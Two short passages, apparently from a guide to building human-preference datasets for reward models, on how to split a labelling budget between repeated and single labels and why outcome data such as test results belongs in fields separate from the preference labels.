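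For a fixed number of labels, collecting several per pair makes the estimated average less precise because fewer pairs are covered. Suppose people prefer the higher-scoring response 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points between pairs. Collecting three labels per pair then makes the variance of the estimated average about 29% higher than collecting one. A developer can collect three or more labels for a random sample of pairs in each context to measure disagreement, have some annotators label a few pairs twice to measure noise, and spend the rest of the budget on single labels.

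The set should also record outcomes where they exist, in separate fields from the original preference. Examples are whether the code passed thorough tests, whether an expert confirmed the tax advice, and whether the user still approved of a message a month after sending it. If 70% of people preferred a program that failed its tests, a reward model that predicted 70% was right about their preference but misjudged the program. The developer needs both facts to decide what to correct. A poem may have no outcome to record, in which case the developer should leave the field empty rather than fill it with a language model's verdict.
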